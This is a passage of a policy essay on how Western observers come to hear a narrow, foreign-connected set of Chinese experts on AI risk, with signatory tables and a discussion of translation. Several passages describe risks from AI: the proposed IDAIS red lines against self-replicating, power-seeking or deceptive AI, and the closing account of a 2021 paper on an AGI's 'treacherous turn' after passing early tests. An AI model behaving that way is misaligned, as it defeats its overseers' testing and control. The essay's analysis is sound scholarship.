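# Selection bias in the Chinese voices on AI risk that Western observers hear

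## The Chinese voices Western readers hear, and the objection to relying on them

The United States and China build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence, so Westerners have good reason to ask how the Chinese see its dangers. Much of the discussion concerns catastrophic AI risk, the risk that AI causes mass death or worse through misuse or loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it.

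Most Western observers do not read Chinese, so they learn about Chinese views on AI risk largely from a small group of scientists and policy scholars who speak in English, sign joint statements with foreign colleagues and attend unofficial meetings. Here, an interlocutor is any Chinese person whom Western observers talk to or read on AI risk. Many of the meetings are Track II dialogues, in which experts from rival countries talk without speaking for any government. In a Track 1.5 meeting, officials also attend, but in a private capacity.

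Western writers often draw an optimistic inference from these voices. They reason that because prominent Chinese scientists warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, China shares the fear and so may be a partner in reducing the danger. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) described an argument he often hears from people around the AI industry, that America should slow down but cannot do so unless China does, and that China will not. Anyone who accepts the optimistic inference has reason to doubt that China will refuse to slow down. Thompson also noticed that the people making the pessimistic argument often began by admitting they were not China experts, so both sides have thin evidence.

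### The inference at work

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, made an early and careful case in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024). He saw "mounting evidence that China does indeed share these concerns" about AI safety. He began with scientists. In 2021 Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Gao and his co-authors argued that such a system might improve itself until it far surpassed humans, and that the result would be catastrophic without countermeasures. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, joined the Western pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a paper that warned of human extinction. Xue Lan, a leading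 scholar of technology policy, also signed it. Yao then attended the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists.

Sheehan looked for the scientists' concerns in official texts, rather than assuming that the state shared them, and found some. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 contained a call to keep AI under human control, and in July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders called for a system of AI safety oversight. Sheehan expressed doubts about nearly all of this evidence. For instance, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI at a British summit in 2023, but it also had reason to fear exclusion from international rule-making, and the declaration placed no new requirements on anyone. He concluded only that even narrow technical exchange would require both countries to recognise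 a common threat, and that this recognition seemed closer than it had a year before.

He has since refined his account. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control in a framework from China's most influential AI standards body, alongside the Party's unchanged attention to information content. In July 2026 Sheehan, in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own security, whatever the other does. This form of partnership requires neither trust nor a binding agreement. Two months later he told Thompson that Americans read every AI development as a clue to whether AGI is close, and that safety advocates had long been drawn to the conclusion that it is, while China's political leadership had not. In November, Sheehan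 and Sophie Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, described official pushback against American calls to slow down, but scepticism rather than rejection among Chinese technologists and policy experts.

Other writers have drawn the inference with fewer reservations. In July 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that warns of extinction from AI, published a memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, to document a Chinese desire to coordinate. Seven of its twelve entries concern statements by the Chinese government or its leaders, including Xi's call that month for measures to "forestall loss of control". These entries do not depend on which scholars Westerners meet, although all seven come from diplomacy or from speeches and documents with a foreign audience. The other five rely on four people: Yao, Xue, Xiao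 Qian of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng appears in four of these five. MIRI drew on his briefing to the United Nations Security Council, two open letters from American organisations, an interview and a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders.

A Western account can rely even more heavily on a single Chinese interlocutor. In *Chinese AI*, an episode of the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host Nathan Labenz interviewed Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. Labenz concluded that the two countries' AI communities were, to a first approximation, pursuing much the same goals. He acknowledged that he had never been to China and claimed no expertise in its politics. In a later episode, *Nathan Goes to China*, he drew on Concordia AI again, this time using its safety scores for 47 models.

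The conclusion also appears in opinion columns and policy proposals. In 2026, a columnist in Jewish World Review cited Concordia AI's annual report and then wrote that "the challenge isn't convincing China to take the risks seriously". Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* relies on Sheehan to suggest that China might be ready for safety talks.

### Three separate complaints

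Kyle Chan (2026) wrote in *China is scared of AI* that AI safety experts too often assume China shares their concerns. The objection has three parts, each requiring different evidence.

One part of the objection is that the people Westerners hear are unusual. A Chinese expert who takes part in an international dialogue on AI risk probably speaks good English, has foreign colleagues and finds the subject important enough to travel for. Tse worked with a research centre founded at Oxford and consulted for OpenAI before he started Concordia AI. Few people in Chinese AI have a similar history, though this doesn't make him wrong or insincere. Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias. It arises when the people observed differ from the target population, the people one draws conclusions about. Suppose someone stands at the door of a gym and asks how often people exercise. Every answer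 may be honest, but the average will be far too high for the town, and questioning a thousand more gym members will not correct it.

Selection bias can also make China look more hostile to Western warnings than it is. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a report for the state-run *Global Times*, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who attributed both the American calls for a slowdown and the American refusals to a wish to contain China. A foreigner who read only that newspaper would also be relying on a selection of Chinese voices, made by different people for different purposes.

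Another complaint is that interlocutors may speak differently to foreigners than to Chinese listeners, which is called an audience effect. This would be a measurement error rather than a selection error, because observers can choose the right people and still misjudge what they think. Talking to more people would not fix it. Observers would need to compare what the same person says to foreign and Chinese audiences on the same question at about the same time.

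Such comparisons are easy to get wrong, as Gao's case shows. At a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026 he said "Development is paramount", according to the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He was speaking five years after his 2021 paper and answering a different question, whether to slow AI down, so the apparent reversal may not be one. He still favoured limits on systems that could go beyond their design or rewrite their own goals. A person can fear loss of control and still oppose a slowdown, which weakens the argument from shared fear to partnership whether or not any audience effect exists.

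The remaining complaint is that Westerners seldom hear about the subject from Chinese company executives, engineers, or members of the armed forces and security services. Even if the interlocutors were typical of Chinese scholars, generals might hold different views. The little that Westerners hear from industry can also differ from what scholars say. According to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the kind of risk that American companies debate, and suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could feel it. Chan thinks the political leadership worries more about deepfakes of leaders, forbidden statements on Taiwan and social unrest than about extinction, though he sees some limited signs of attention to large-scale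 threats.

### One word for safety and security

Translation adds another difficulty, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. In English, "AI safety" often suggests preventing accidents and catastrophes, while "security" suggests hackers, spies or threats to the state. A Chinese official can say *anquan* and mean any of these, so a translator has to choose between "safety" and "security".

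For years, senior Party leaders said that China must ensure AI is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". A reader who knows the Western debate will take "safe" and "controllable" as a promise to keep powerful AI from escaping human control. Sheehan judged that, in context, the leaders seemed to mean national security and sovereign control over the technology. He translated the term as "safe/secure" to keep the ambiguity visible.

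At other times *anquan* covers censorship. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge whose English version spoke of "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took it as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers agreed on the need for safeguards against catastrophe. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, compared it with a standard that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025, also in the name of *anquan*. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity, and requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing their models' answers. Ten of the seventeen signatories had contributed to it. Colville inferred that the companies probably understood the pledge in the same way, with political security first.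 The overlap makes that plausible for some of the text but does not prove it, since a company can help write a censorship rule and also worry about runaway systems. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by AI Frontiers, points out that the pledge closely mirrored commitments that AI developers from around the world had made in Seoul.

*Anquan* does not always conceal censorship, either. When the Party's leaders called for AI safety oversight in July 2024, they placed the call near food and drug safety, disaster relief and biosafety, and dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concluded with confidence from this placement that they had large-scale threats to public safety in mind, though which ones remained unclear. Readers can tell whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security" only from the surrounding text, since official English versions give limited help.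 The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, uses "security" in the first item of one list of principles and "safety" two items later.

### What "China shares the fear" might mean

The sentence "China shares the fear" can express at least three claims, and the objection bears on each of them differently.

The weakest claim is only that some serious Chinese experts are worried about catastrophic AI risk. A few sincere and competent people are enough to make it true, even if they are atypical, so selection bias doesn't undermine it. An audience effect or a mistranslation could, because either might make a speaker seem worried when they are not.

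A claim of prevalence, that most people in some group are worried, has no definite meaning until one names the group, which might be Chinese AI researchers, university students or the whole public. Its reliability then depends on how the observer found the people he heard from. Evidence of growth doesn't establish what proportion of the group is worried. For example, the Jewish World Review column reported that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. That is a marked change, but it doesn't show what share of Chinese researchers works on the problem or worries about it. AI Frontiers published a similar caution in 2025, that relative progress in China did not prove a high absolute level of concern.

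A separate claim is that the people who decide China's AI policy share the worry, or act on the advice of those who do. A few well-placed advisers might reveal a great deal about this that a representative survey of researchers could miss. Sheehan observed in 2024 that academics tend to fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, and that business leaders are less willing and less able than their American counterparts to shape public debate. On that view, an organiser who invites senior professors has found people close to policy, however few they are. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* rests on the same idea, that not all policy comes from Xi, so what leading scientists say offers clues to where it may go.

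Analysts disagree about how much such advice influences policy. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, academics still debate AI governance intensely, but the government has become much more cautious, and many of the academics' discussions seem to have little effect on policymaking.

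## How Chinese speakers come to be invited, translated and quoted

Andrew Yao spent about thirty years at American universities, finishing at Princeton, before moving to Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2004. In 2023, when Western scientists looked for Chinese colleagues willing to discuss extreme risks from AI, he was an obvious person to ask. He founded IDAIS that year with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu.

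Few Chinese experts have a background like Yao's, but most of those Western readers encounter have gone through similar steps. They have colleagues abroad and speak English well. An organiser invites them, and their employer and government let them take part. They sign a joint statement, journalists or translators pass on their words, and the next organiser finds them on the previous guest list. People drop out at every step, sometimes because of their opinions about AI and sometimes for unrelated reasons.

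### Ties abroad and good English

Xue Lan earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. He is now dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College, whose master's programme draws about 80 percent of its students from outside China, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads a research centre at Tsinghua, studied in England and later became ambassador to Britain. Tsinghua began under American educational influence and still has many partners abroad, so foreign organisers meet its professors through their ordinary work. They are much less likely to meet an equally able researcher at a provincial university or a state-owned company.

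Foreign ties may also shape opinion. Singer and colleagues traced Chinese concern about catastrophic risk to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, and argued that international statements and summits later helped make the subject respectable in Chinese policy circles. Experts with years of foreign contact had more chances to hear the case for worry, and people who were already worried had a reason to seek out foreign colleagues. Either way, selecting people with foreign ties probably raises the share who are worried, though nobody has measured by how much. A foreign degree isn't essential, however. Zeng Yi took his doctorate in Beijing and has since sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI.

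Language also excludes some people. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers of such meetings, thought that Chinese AI experts often have good English, partly because the field's large conferences are held in English. They accepted that some talented people do not, and that these people may miss the conferences too. They suggested that organisers could favour candidates with particularly fluent English, which would exclude some promising ones, or could bring translators who know machine learning. Someone who reads English papers easily may still hesitate to argue in English about human extinction with a Turing Award winner.

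### What an organiser looks for

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published the guide on 31 October 2023. IDAIS gives the same date for its first meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford. Fynn Heide, one of the guide's three authors, now heads the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS. He and his co-authors drew their advice from Cold War scientific meetings, handbooks of unofficial diplomacy and their own knowledge of the field, and they admitted to limited experience of AI safety dialogues. So the guide shows how a future organiser of IDAIS thought about guests, but it does not record how anyone chose them.

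The guide by Guest and colleagues recommended inviting people who want to solve the problems under discussion, follow the rules of the meeting, have good interpersonal skills and are willing to look beyond official positions. A Chinese engineer who thinks loss of control is science fiction would not meet the first criterion, even if her English were excellent. The guide recommended a mix of hawks and doves on the other countries represented, but not a range of views on whether AI is dangerous.

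It makes sense for a meeting about reducing AI risk to invite people who are worried about it. But readers who treat the guest list as a representative sample of Chinese experts are likely to overestimate how common that worry is.

Guest and colleagues also wanted participants with good connections to the groups the dialogue is meant to influence, which in China would include government. They expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, on average, than the Americans. If organisers followed this advice, the people they invited were more worried than their colleagues but also closer to power.

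The guide recommended mainly technical participants and little discussion of military uses, because talk of national security tends to turn into talk of rivalry. This narrow agenda also excludes people, since military officers and security officials would have little reason to attend.

### Permission to take part

Guest and colleagues warned that institutions might stop invited staff from attending for fear that they would give away technical knowledge to rivals, and that attending might damage participants' reputations. They also recalled that visa problems had kept some scientists from the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings on nuclear arms. They expected close government connections to limit what some Chinese participants could say once they arrived.

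The published signatures give a rough idea of how much a meeting's location affects who signs from China. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists signatories for the first four meetings. Four people who worked in China signed at Ditchley Park in October 2023, thirteen in Beijing in March 2024, about twelve in Venice that September and fifteen in Shanghai in July 2025. Four people from companies or investment firms signed in Beijing and two in Shanghai, compared with one in Venice and none at Ditchley Park. Two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, signed in Shanghai but at none of the other meetings.

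One would expect that pattern if company staff and people close to ministries find it harder to travel. It could also have arisen because a host in Beijing can easily invite more local people, and the series was growing anyway. Whatever the cause, a Western reader who knew only the two European meetings would have seen a more academic group of Chinese signatories than the one in Beijing.

### Signing, and not signing

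Joint statements record only what the signatories agreed on, so a guest who argued against the text and then declined to sign would leave no public trace. The usual rule of such meetings lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it, so they could not attribute the objections to that guest either.

Someone who attends a meeting doesn't always appear on its list of signatories. IDAIS named Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent people at the Shanghai meeting, but he is not on that meeting's list. This is weak evidence that he didn't sign, because the lists contain mistakes. Zhang Ya-Qin is missing from the Venice list, although IDAIS described him as one of the scientists who convened there, and another version of the site, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, marks him as a signatory.

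Guest and colleagues considered whether organisers should keep the guest list secret. Secrecy lowers the political risk of attending and so may bring in people who would otherwise stay away. It also denies participants credit for attending and can make the event less credible. As a possible compromise, they suggested publishing only the names of people who would gain more than they lost from being named, and saying openly that other names were missing. If organisers do this, outsiders hear of the Chinese experts for whom meeting Americans is safe or useful, but not of those who attend at greater political risk.

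The organisers do not name the officials in their IDAIS accounts. After the Beijing meeting, they reported that the scientists had met "senior Chinese officials and CEOs" and that the officials had been enthusiastic about the consensus statement. This is the most interesting remark in the account for anyone who wants to know what the Chinese state thinks, but it is the organisers' own summary of what the officials said in private.

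Other organisers are more open about who came. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, runs a Track II dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. The discussions are off the record, but the committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) names the members of both delegations. Organisers can therefore name participants while keeping the discussions confidential, although semiconductors and data may be safer subjects for a Chinese participant than human extinction.

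The published text also depends on the agenda. In Beijing the signatories proposed red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice they called AI safety a global public good, and in Shanghai they concentrated on deception by AI systems. The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, was about criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors who might use AI for cyberattacks or to make pathogens. Its declaration mentions loss of control only near the end, among the broader risks ahead. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the declaration in both languages. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin both signed it, but the organisers had set the subject, so their signatures don't show that they had stopped worrying about control.

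Published counts of these meetings differ mainly because people counted at different times. Singer and colleagues wrote of three IDAIS statements in June 2025, the month before the Shanghai meeting. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) listed five meetings by June 2026. Counts also depend on which meetings people include. A count of every unofficial US–China meeting that touches on AI would include all eight rounds of the digital-economy dialogue held by October 2025, while a count limited to meetings about catastrophic risk would include none of them.

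### Tsinghua as the point of contact

Fu Ying's Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua has held a Track II dialogue on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since 2019, four years before IDAIS began. Unlike IDAIS guests, its participants are more familiar with foreign policy and defence than with machine learning, so the dialogue has also produced proposals on military AI. Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl wrote about it for Brookings in April 2024, a month before the US and Chinese governments held their first meeting on AI.

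CnAISDA, the network that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, has made Tsinghua's position more formal. Its listed telephone number and address are at the university. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, found that its main job was to represent China abroad. It also advises the government but, unlike the British and American institutes, showed few signs of testing AI models itself. Singer and colleagues named Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng as notable in building it. Its leaders said they had the government's support, which the researchers found credible, though they could not establish the exact relationship.

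Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing in 2024 to become China's official AI safety institute. Zeng announced his own Chinese AI safety network that June. The government avoided choosing one group by joining existing institutions together. Most of the members already worked on advanced AI. The exception was the China Center for Information Industry Development, an industry-ministry body with little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggested that it might be there to represent development, to balance the members who represent safety.

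CnAISDA held its launch event at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, although MIRI dates the network's founding to June. Since the launch, foreign organisers who want a Chinese partner on AI safety have had an obvious place to write to. This saves them time, but also means fewer of them need to look for people the network does not already know.

The example of CnAISDA suggests that Western observers can influence Chinese opinion as well as sample it. Singer and colleagues argued that the presence of senior Chinese figures at foreign summits and on foreign statements gave AI safety legitimacy in China, and that the British and American institutes gave those figures a model to copy. On this account, the invitations helped make the guests important. An atypical scientist with good English may have become, a few years later, someone the government consults, partly because foreigners kept inviting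 him.

### A panel in the Capitol and what people took from it

On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public discussion in the Capitol on the existential risks of AI. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined online (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*, 2026), so neither needed a visa. The other speakers were David Krueger of the University of Montreal and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark had signed the first IDAIS statement alongside Zeng and the fourth alongside Xue. Sanders had also looked into his guests, and he quoted an earlier lecture in which Xue had called geopolitical rivalry "the big elephant in the room".

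Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders for inviting Chinese scientists, and that he answered that if President Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists could sit down with each other. A politician with more to lose might have left the Chinese scientists out. The audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

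Journalists then described the same two guests differently. Broadband Breakfast called all the speakers computer scientists in its headline. Fox News called the two men "Chinese AI governance officials" and noted that Xue chaired a committee backed by the science ministry. Xue told the panel that he had been a student of science and technology policy his whole life, which makes him neither a computer scientist nor quite an official. The label matters because readers will take a scientist's warning as a technical judgement and an official's as a position of the Chinese state.

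Quotation further narrowed what Western readers heard. Tsinghua University's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) prints Xue's answers at length. He attributed the weakness of international efforts to uncertainty about the risks, technology that moves faster than governance, and geopolitics. He defended China's regulation as an attempt to balance innovation with safety, in which the government updates its rules quickly and avoids heavy punishment where a nudge is enough. He rejected the idea that China and the United States are in an AI race, and he called for poorer countries to get access to the technology. MIRI's memo quoted only one sentence from these answers, in which Xue said that existing efforts were fragmented and less effective than they should be.

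The sentence is genuine, and quoting it made sense in a memo on Chinese interest in cooperation. But the speaker sounds more alarmed in the memo than in the transcript. Tsinghua was selective too. It published only Sanders's exchanges with its own professor and left out what Zeng said.

Translators and reporters make similar choices about experts who never appear at such events. In May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to open an official AI dialogue, Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, summarised Chinese reactions for English readers. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* gave an entry each to Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao, both of Fu Ying's centre, to Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, and to an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected foreign policy think tank. The news agency AFP also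 quoted Sun on the agreement, in a report that TAG24 published as *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

The newsletter included some disagreement. Cai warned that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that America had drawn up alone, and that AI security must not become an excuse to restrict open-source models or the movement of researchers. But all four entries came from people or institutions that work on foreign policy, and they were written in the week of a summit. Chinese engineers with no view on relations with Washington had no reason to write anything that week, so the newsletter had nothing of theirs to translate.

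### Thirteen names on eight lists

The last step is the next invitation. Comparing published lists of names is one way to see how often it goes to the same people. The table below uses eight lists: the signatories of the first four IDAIS statements; the byline of the 2024 article in *Science* that warned of extreme AI risks; the senior advisers and expert panel of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio led; the steering committee of Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a joint text on safety research; and the speakers on the Sanders panel. The table includes everyone who works in China and appears on at least two of the lists.

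| Name and institution | IDAIS Oxford 2023 | IDAIS Beijing 2024 | IDAIS Venice 2024 | IDAIS Shanghai 2025 | *Science* article 2024 | Safety Report 2026 | Singapore Consensus 2026 | Sanders panel 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao, Tsinghua | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | 7 |
| Zhang Ya-Qin, Tsinghua | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | 7 |
| Xue Lan, Tsinghua | | ● | ● | ● | ● | | ● | ● | 6 |
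| Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | ● | ● | ● | | | ● | | ● | 5 |
| Fu Ying, Tsinghua | | ● | ● | ● | | | | | 3 |
| Zhang HongJiang, Beijing Academy of AI | ● | ● | ● | | | | | | 3 |
| Wang Zhongyuan, Beijing Academy of AI | | ● | ● | | | | | | 2 |
| Yang Yaodong, Peking University | | ● | ● | | | | | | 2 |
| Tian Tian, RealAI | | ● | | ● | | | | | 2 |
| He Tianxing, Tsinghua | | | ● | ● | | | | | 2 |
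| Lu Chaochao, Shanghai AI Laboratory | | | ● | ● | | | | | 2 |
| Gao Qiqi, Fudan University | | | | ● | ● | | | | 2 |
| Brian Tse, Concordia AI | | | | ● | | | ● | | 2 |

The table omits the London meeting because Tsinghua's written account names only two of the Chinese participants. It also omits the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, which Zeng signed, because the Center collected signatures through a form on its website, so the list of signatories is weak evidence of who received an invitation.

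The five most frequent names account for 28 of the 45 appearances in the table, or 62 percent. (Fu Ying and Zhang HongJiang tie for fifth place, so counting either gives the same total.) Another thirteen people who work in China appear on one list each. Including them lowers the top five's share to 28 of 58 appearances, or 48 percent. The five people from Tsinghua in the table account for 25 of its 45 appearances.

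The concentration is stronger without the IDAIS meetings, where Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin would be expected to appear because they helped to found IDAIS. Eleven of the fourteen Chinese appearances on the other four lists belong to Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Zeng. All eight lists concern AI safety, so the table shows only who speaks for China in that circle. Lists from trade conferences or robotics would have other names at the top.

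At least nine of the thirteen have studied or worked abroad or for a foreign institution, including Yao, Xue, Fu and Tse, who are discussed above. Zhang Ya-Qin has an American doctorate and spent many years at Microsoft. Zhang HongJiang earned his doctorate in Denmark and worked at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in California. Yang and Lu earned theirs in England, and He Tianxing earned his at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Only Tian runs an AI company, and none is a serving officer or a security official.

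Outside the core group, the guest lists change more than this suggests. Guest and colleagues described a trade-off in which inviting the same people again builds trust, while inviting new ones widens participation. Eight of the fifteen Chinese signatories in Shanghai had not signed any earlier IDAIS statement. Over four meetings, 25 people who work in China signed a warning about advanced AI, and several of them run important laboratories. This is good evidence that the worry extends beyond a handful of famous professors, but Western writers keep naming the same few people, as MIRI did in its memo.

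### Selection on paper

A researcher who works from documents avoids visas and guest lists but still faces selection bias. In 2024 Akash Wasil and Tim Durgin compiled public statements by technical and policy leaders for their paper *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. They searched by keyword and favoured statements about extreme risk. They found experts in both countries who worried about AGI, AI that rapidly improves itself and systems that escape human control.

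A keyword search for "extinction" can show that some Chinese experts mention the risk, but not how common this is, because it excludes everyone who wrote about something else. If a thousand Chinese experts publish an opinion on AI in a given year and a paper has room to quote twenty, the paper will look much the same whether twenty of the thousand mention extinction or six hundred do. To tell these cases apart, one would also have to count the experts who did not mention it.

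Counts of safety papers also often omit the total number of AI papers. Singer and colleagues reported a noticeable rise in Chinese technical work on AI safety without giving that total, which was also missing from the growth figure in Jewish World Review. In a hypothetical case, if safety papers rose from 50 a month to 80 while all AI papers rose from 5,000 to 8,000, the safety count would grow by 60 percent but its share would stay at 1 percent.

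Even the share would need careful interpretation. Singer and colleagues' examples include surveys of alignment, the work of keeping an AI system's behaviour in line with human intentions, and SALAD-Bench, a set of tests for dangerous abilities such as helping with chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Some people who build such tests fear a catastrophe, but others may build them because regulators require testing or conferences accept the papers.

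For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Saad Siddiqui and colleagues instead collected more than forty policy and corporate documents from the two countries, read them in the original languages and recorded which risks and remedies each side discussed. The two sides overlapped mostly on less dramatic matters, such as the reliability of AI systems and the transparency of algorithms. Because the researchers did not search for extreme risk, they could notice when a document left it out, and readers can compare how much attention each topic received.

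Their method also has limits. Someone had to choose the forty documents, and government and company documents show what institutions chose to publish, which may differ from what their staff believe. Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum and has signed IDAIS statements himself, so he belongs to the circle whose views are in question. If anything, this makes the result more persuasive, because he had some reason to hope the documents would show more shared fear of catastrophe than they did.

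### The people at the official table

None of the thirteen people in the table has been named as a member of a Chinese delegation to official AI talks with the United States. The first such talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. According to the ministry, its other members came from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office and from the agencies for science, economic planning, internet regulation and industry.

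The governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for about two years. In 2026 they put a new dialogue under their trade negotiations, with Vice Premier He Lifeng in charge for China and Bessent for the United States, according to a commerce ministry statement reported that September in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry said that the first session had already taken place and that the next would follow by the end of November. But the American administration described the November talks as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A writer who refers to the "first" US–China dialogue on AI could therefore mean May 2024, September 2026 or November 2026. The announcements name He and Bessent but not the rest of either team.

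The contrast with IDAIS comes partly from who chooses the participants. Guest and colleagues pointed out that each government generally sends whom it likes to a meeting between governments. No organiser screens the delegates for a constructive attitude to AI safety, and a state that puts its trade negotiator in charge may be thinking about tariffs and chips as well as runaway AI.

Still, some of what the experts proposed has reached the official agenda. Writing just before the May summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggested narrow steps, including technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI systems and a way to communicate about AI incidents. In November, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said that the two governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and were setting up a direct channel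 for warnings about serious incidents. The match does not prove that anyone in government took the ideas from Xiao, since both are standard proposals that American officials could just as easily have raised. But Xue Lan is an outside adviser to the State Council, the cabinet in which He Lifeng sits, so the ideas of the experts whom Westerners meet may reach the negotiators even if those experts never join the delegation.

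## What the same people say to foreign and to Chinese audiences

In April 2023 a pseudonymous Chinese contributor to an online forum popular with Western AI safety researchers accused Chinese scientists of saying what their Western colleagues want to hear. China had just published draft rules for generative AI, and some Western readers hoped this meant Beijing might join a treaty to limit the technology. The contributor thought they were hopeful because they didn't know China. The contributor argued that Chinese scientists have learned which words help to get a paper published abroad, such as those about diversity and inclusion, and that a warning about AI in a paper from Peking University might be there for the same reason. In a later comment the contributor compared AI safety to land acknowledgements, the statements about Indigenous peoples that many North American institutions recite at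 events, and said Chinese researchers privately found it absurd.

One reader replied that the post cited almost no evidence, although its claims were factual and links to Chinese sources could have supported them. The contributor's own anecdotes gave those claims little support. The contributor wrote that colleagues who heard about AI risk found it interesting and said they would consider working on it if the pay were good, which people who thought the idea absurd probably would not have said. Another commenter also offered just an anecdote, about an interview on AI safety in a Chinese magazine that drew more than 100,000 views and only friendly comments.

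If the charge is right, the same scientists will warn of catastrophe less often, or more mildly, when they address Chinese listeners in Chinese than when they address foreigners. Researchers can test this by comparing what each scientist says to the two audiences.

Logogram points out that most of the warnings it collected from three prominent scientists were in Chinese and on Chinese platforms. Many came from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. That is hard to explain if the purpose was to mislead foreigners. Logogram thought it plausible that some experts speak about AI safety mainly to join a global class of far-sighted thinkers, especially if their interest is recent and shallow. Someone with that motive might say the same thing in both languages, so comparing what they tell each audience would not reveal it.

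### A warning written for Chinese engineers

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) appeared in a Chinese engineering journal. Gao Wen was the last of its seven listed authors, just after Huang Tiejun of Peking University. The paper traces the danger to three sources: models that nobody can explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine "consciousness" that people cannot control.

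They argued that people could control an AGI at first, but could not be sure it would keep obeying once it had improved itself beyond human abilities. They called this moment the "treacherous turn", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They also saw that testing might not help, since a system that behaved well in early tests could later change its strategy. Their remedies included explicit limits on what an AGI may do, monitoring that could interrupt it, and an attempt to give it human values.

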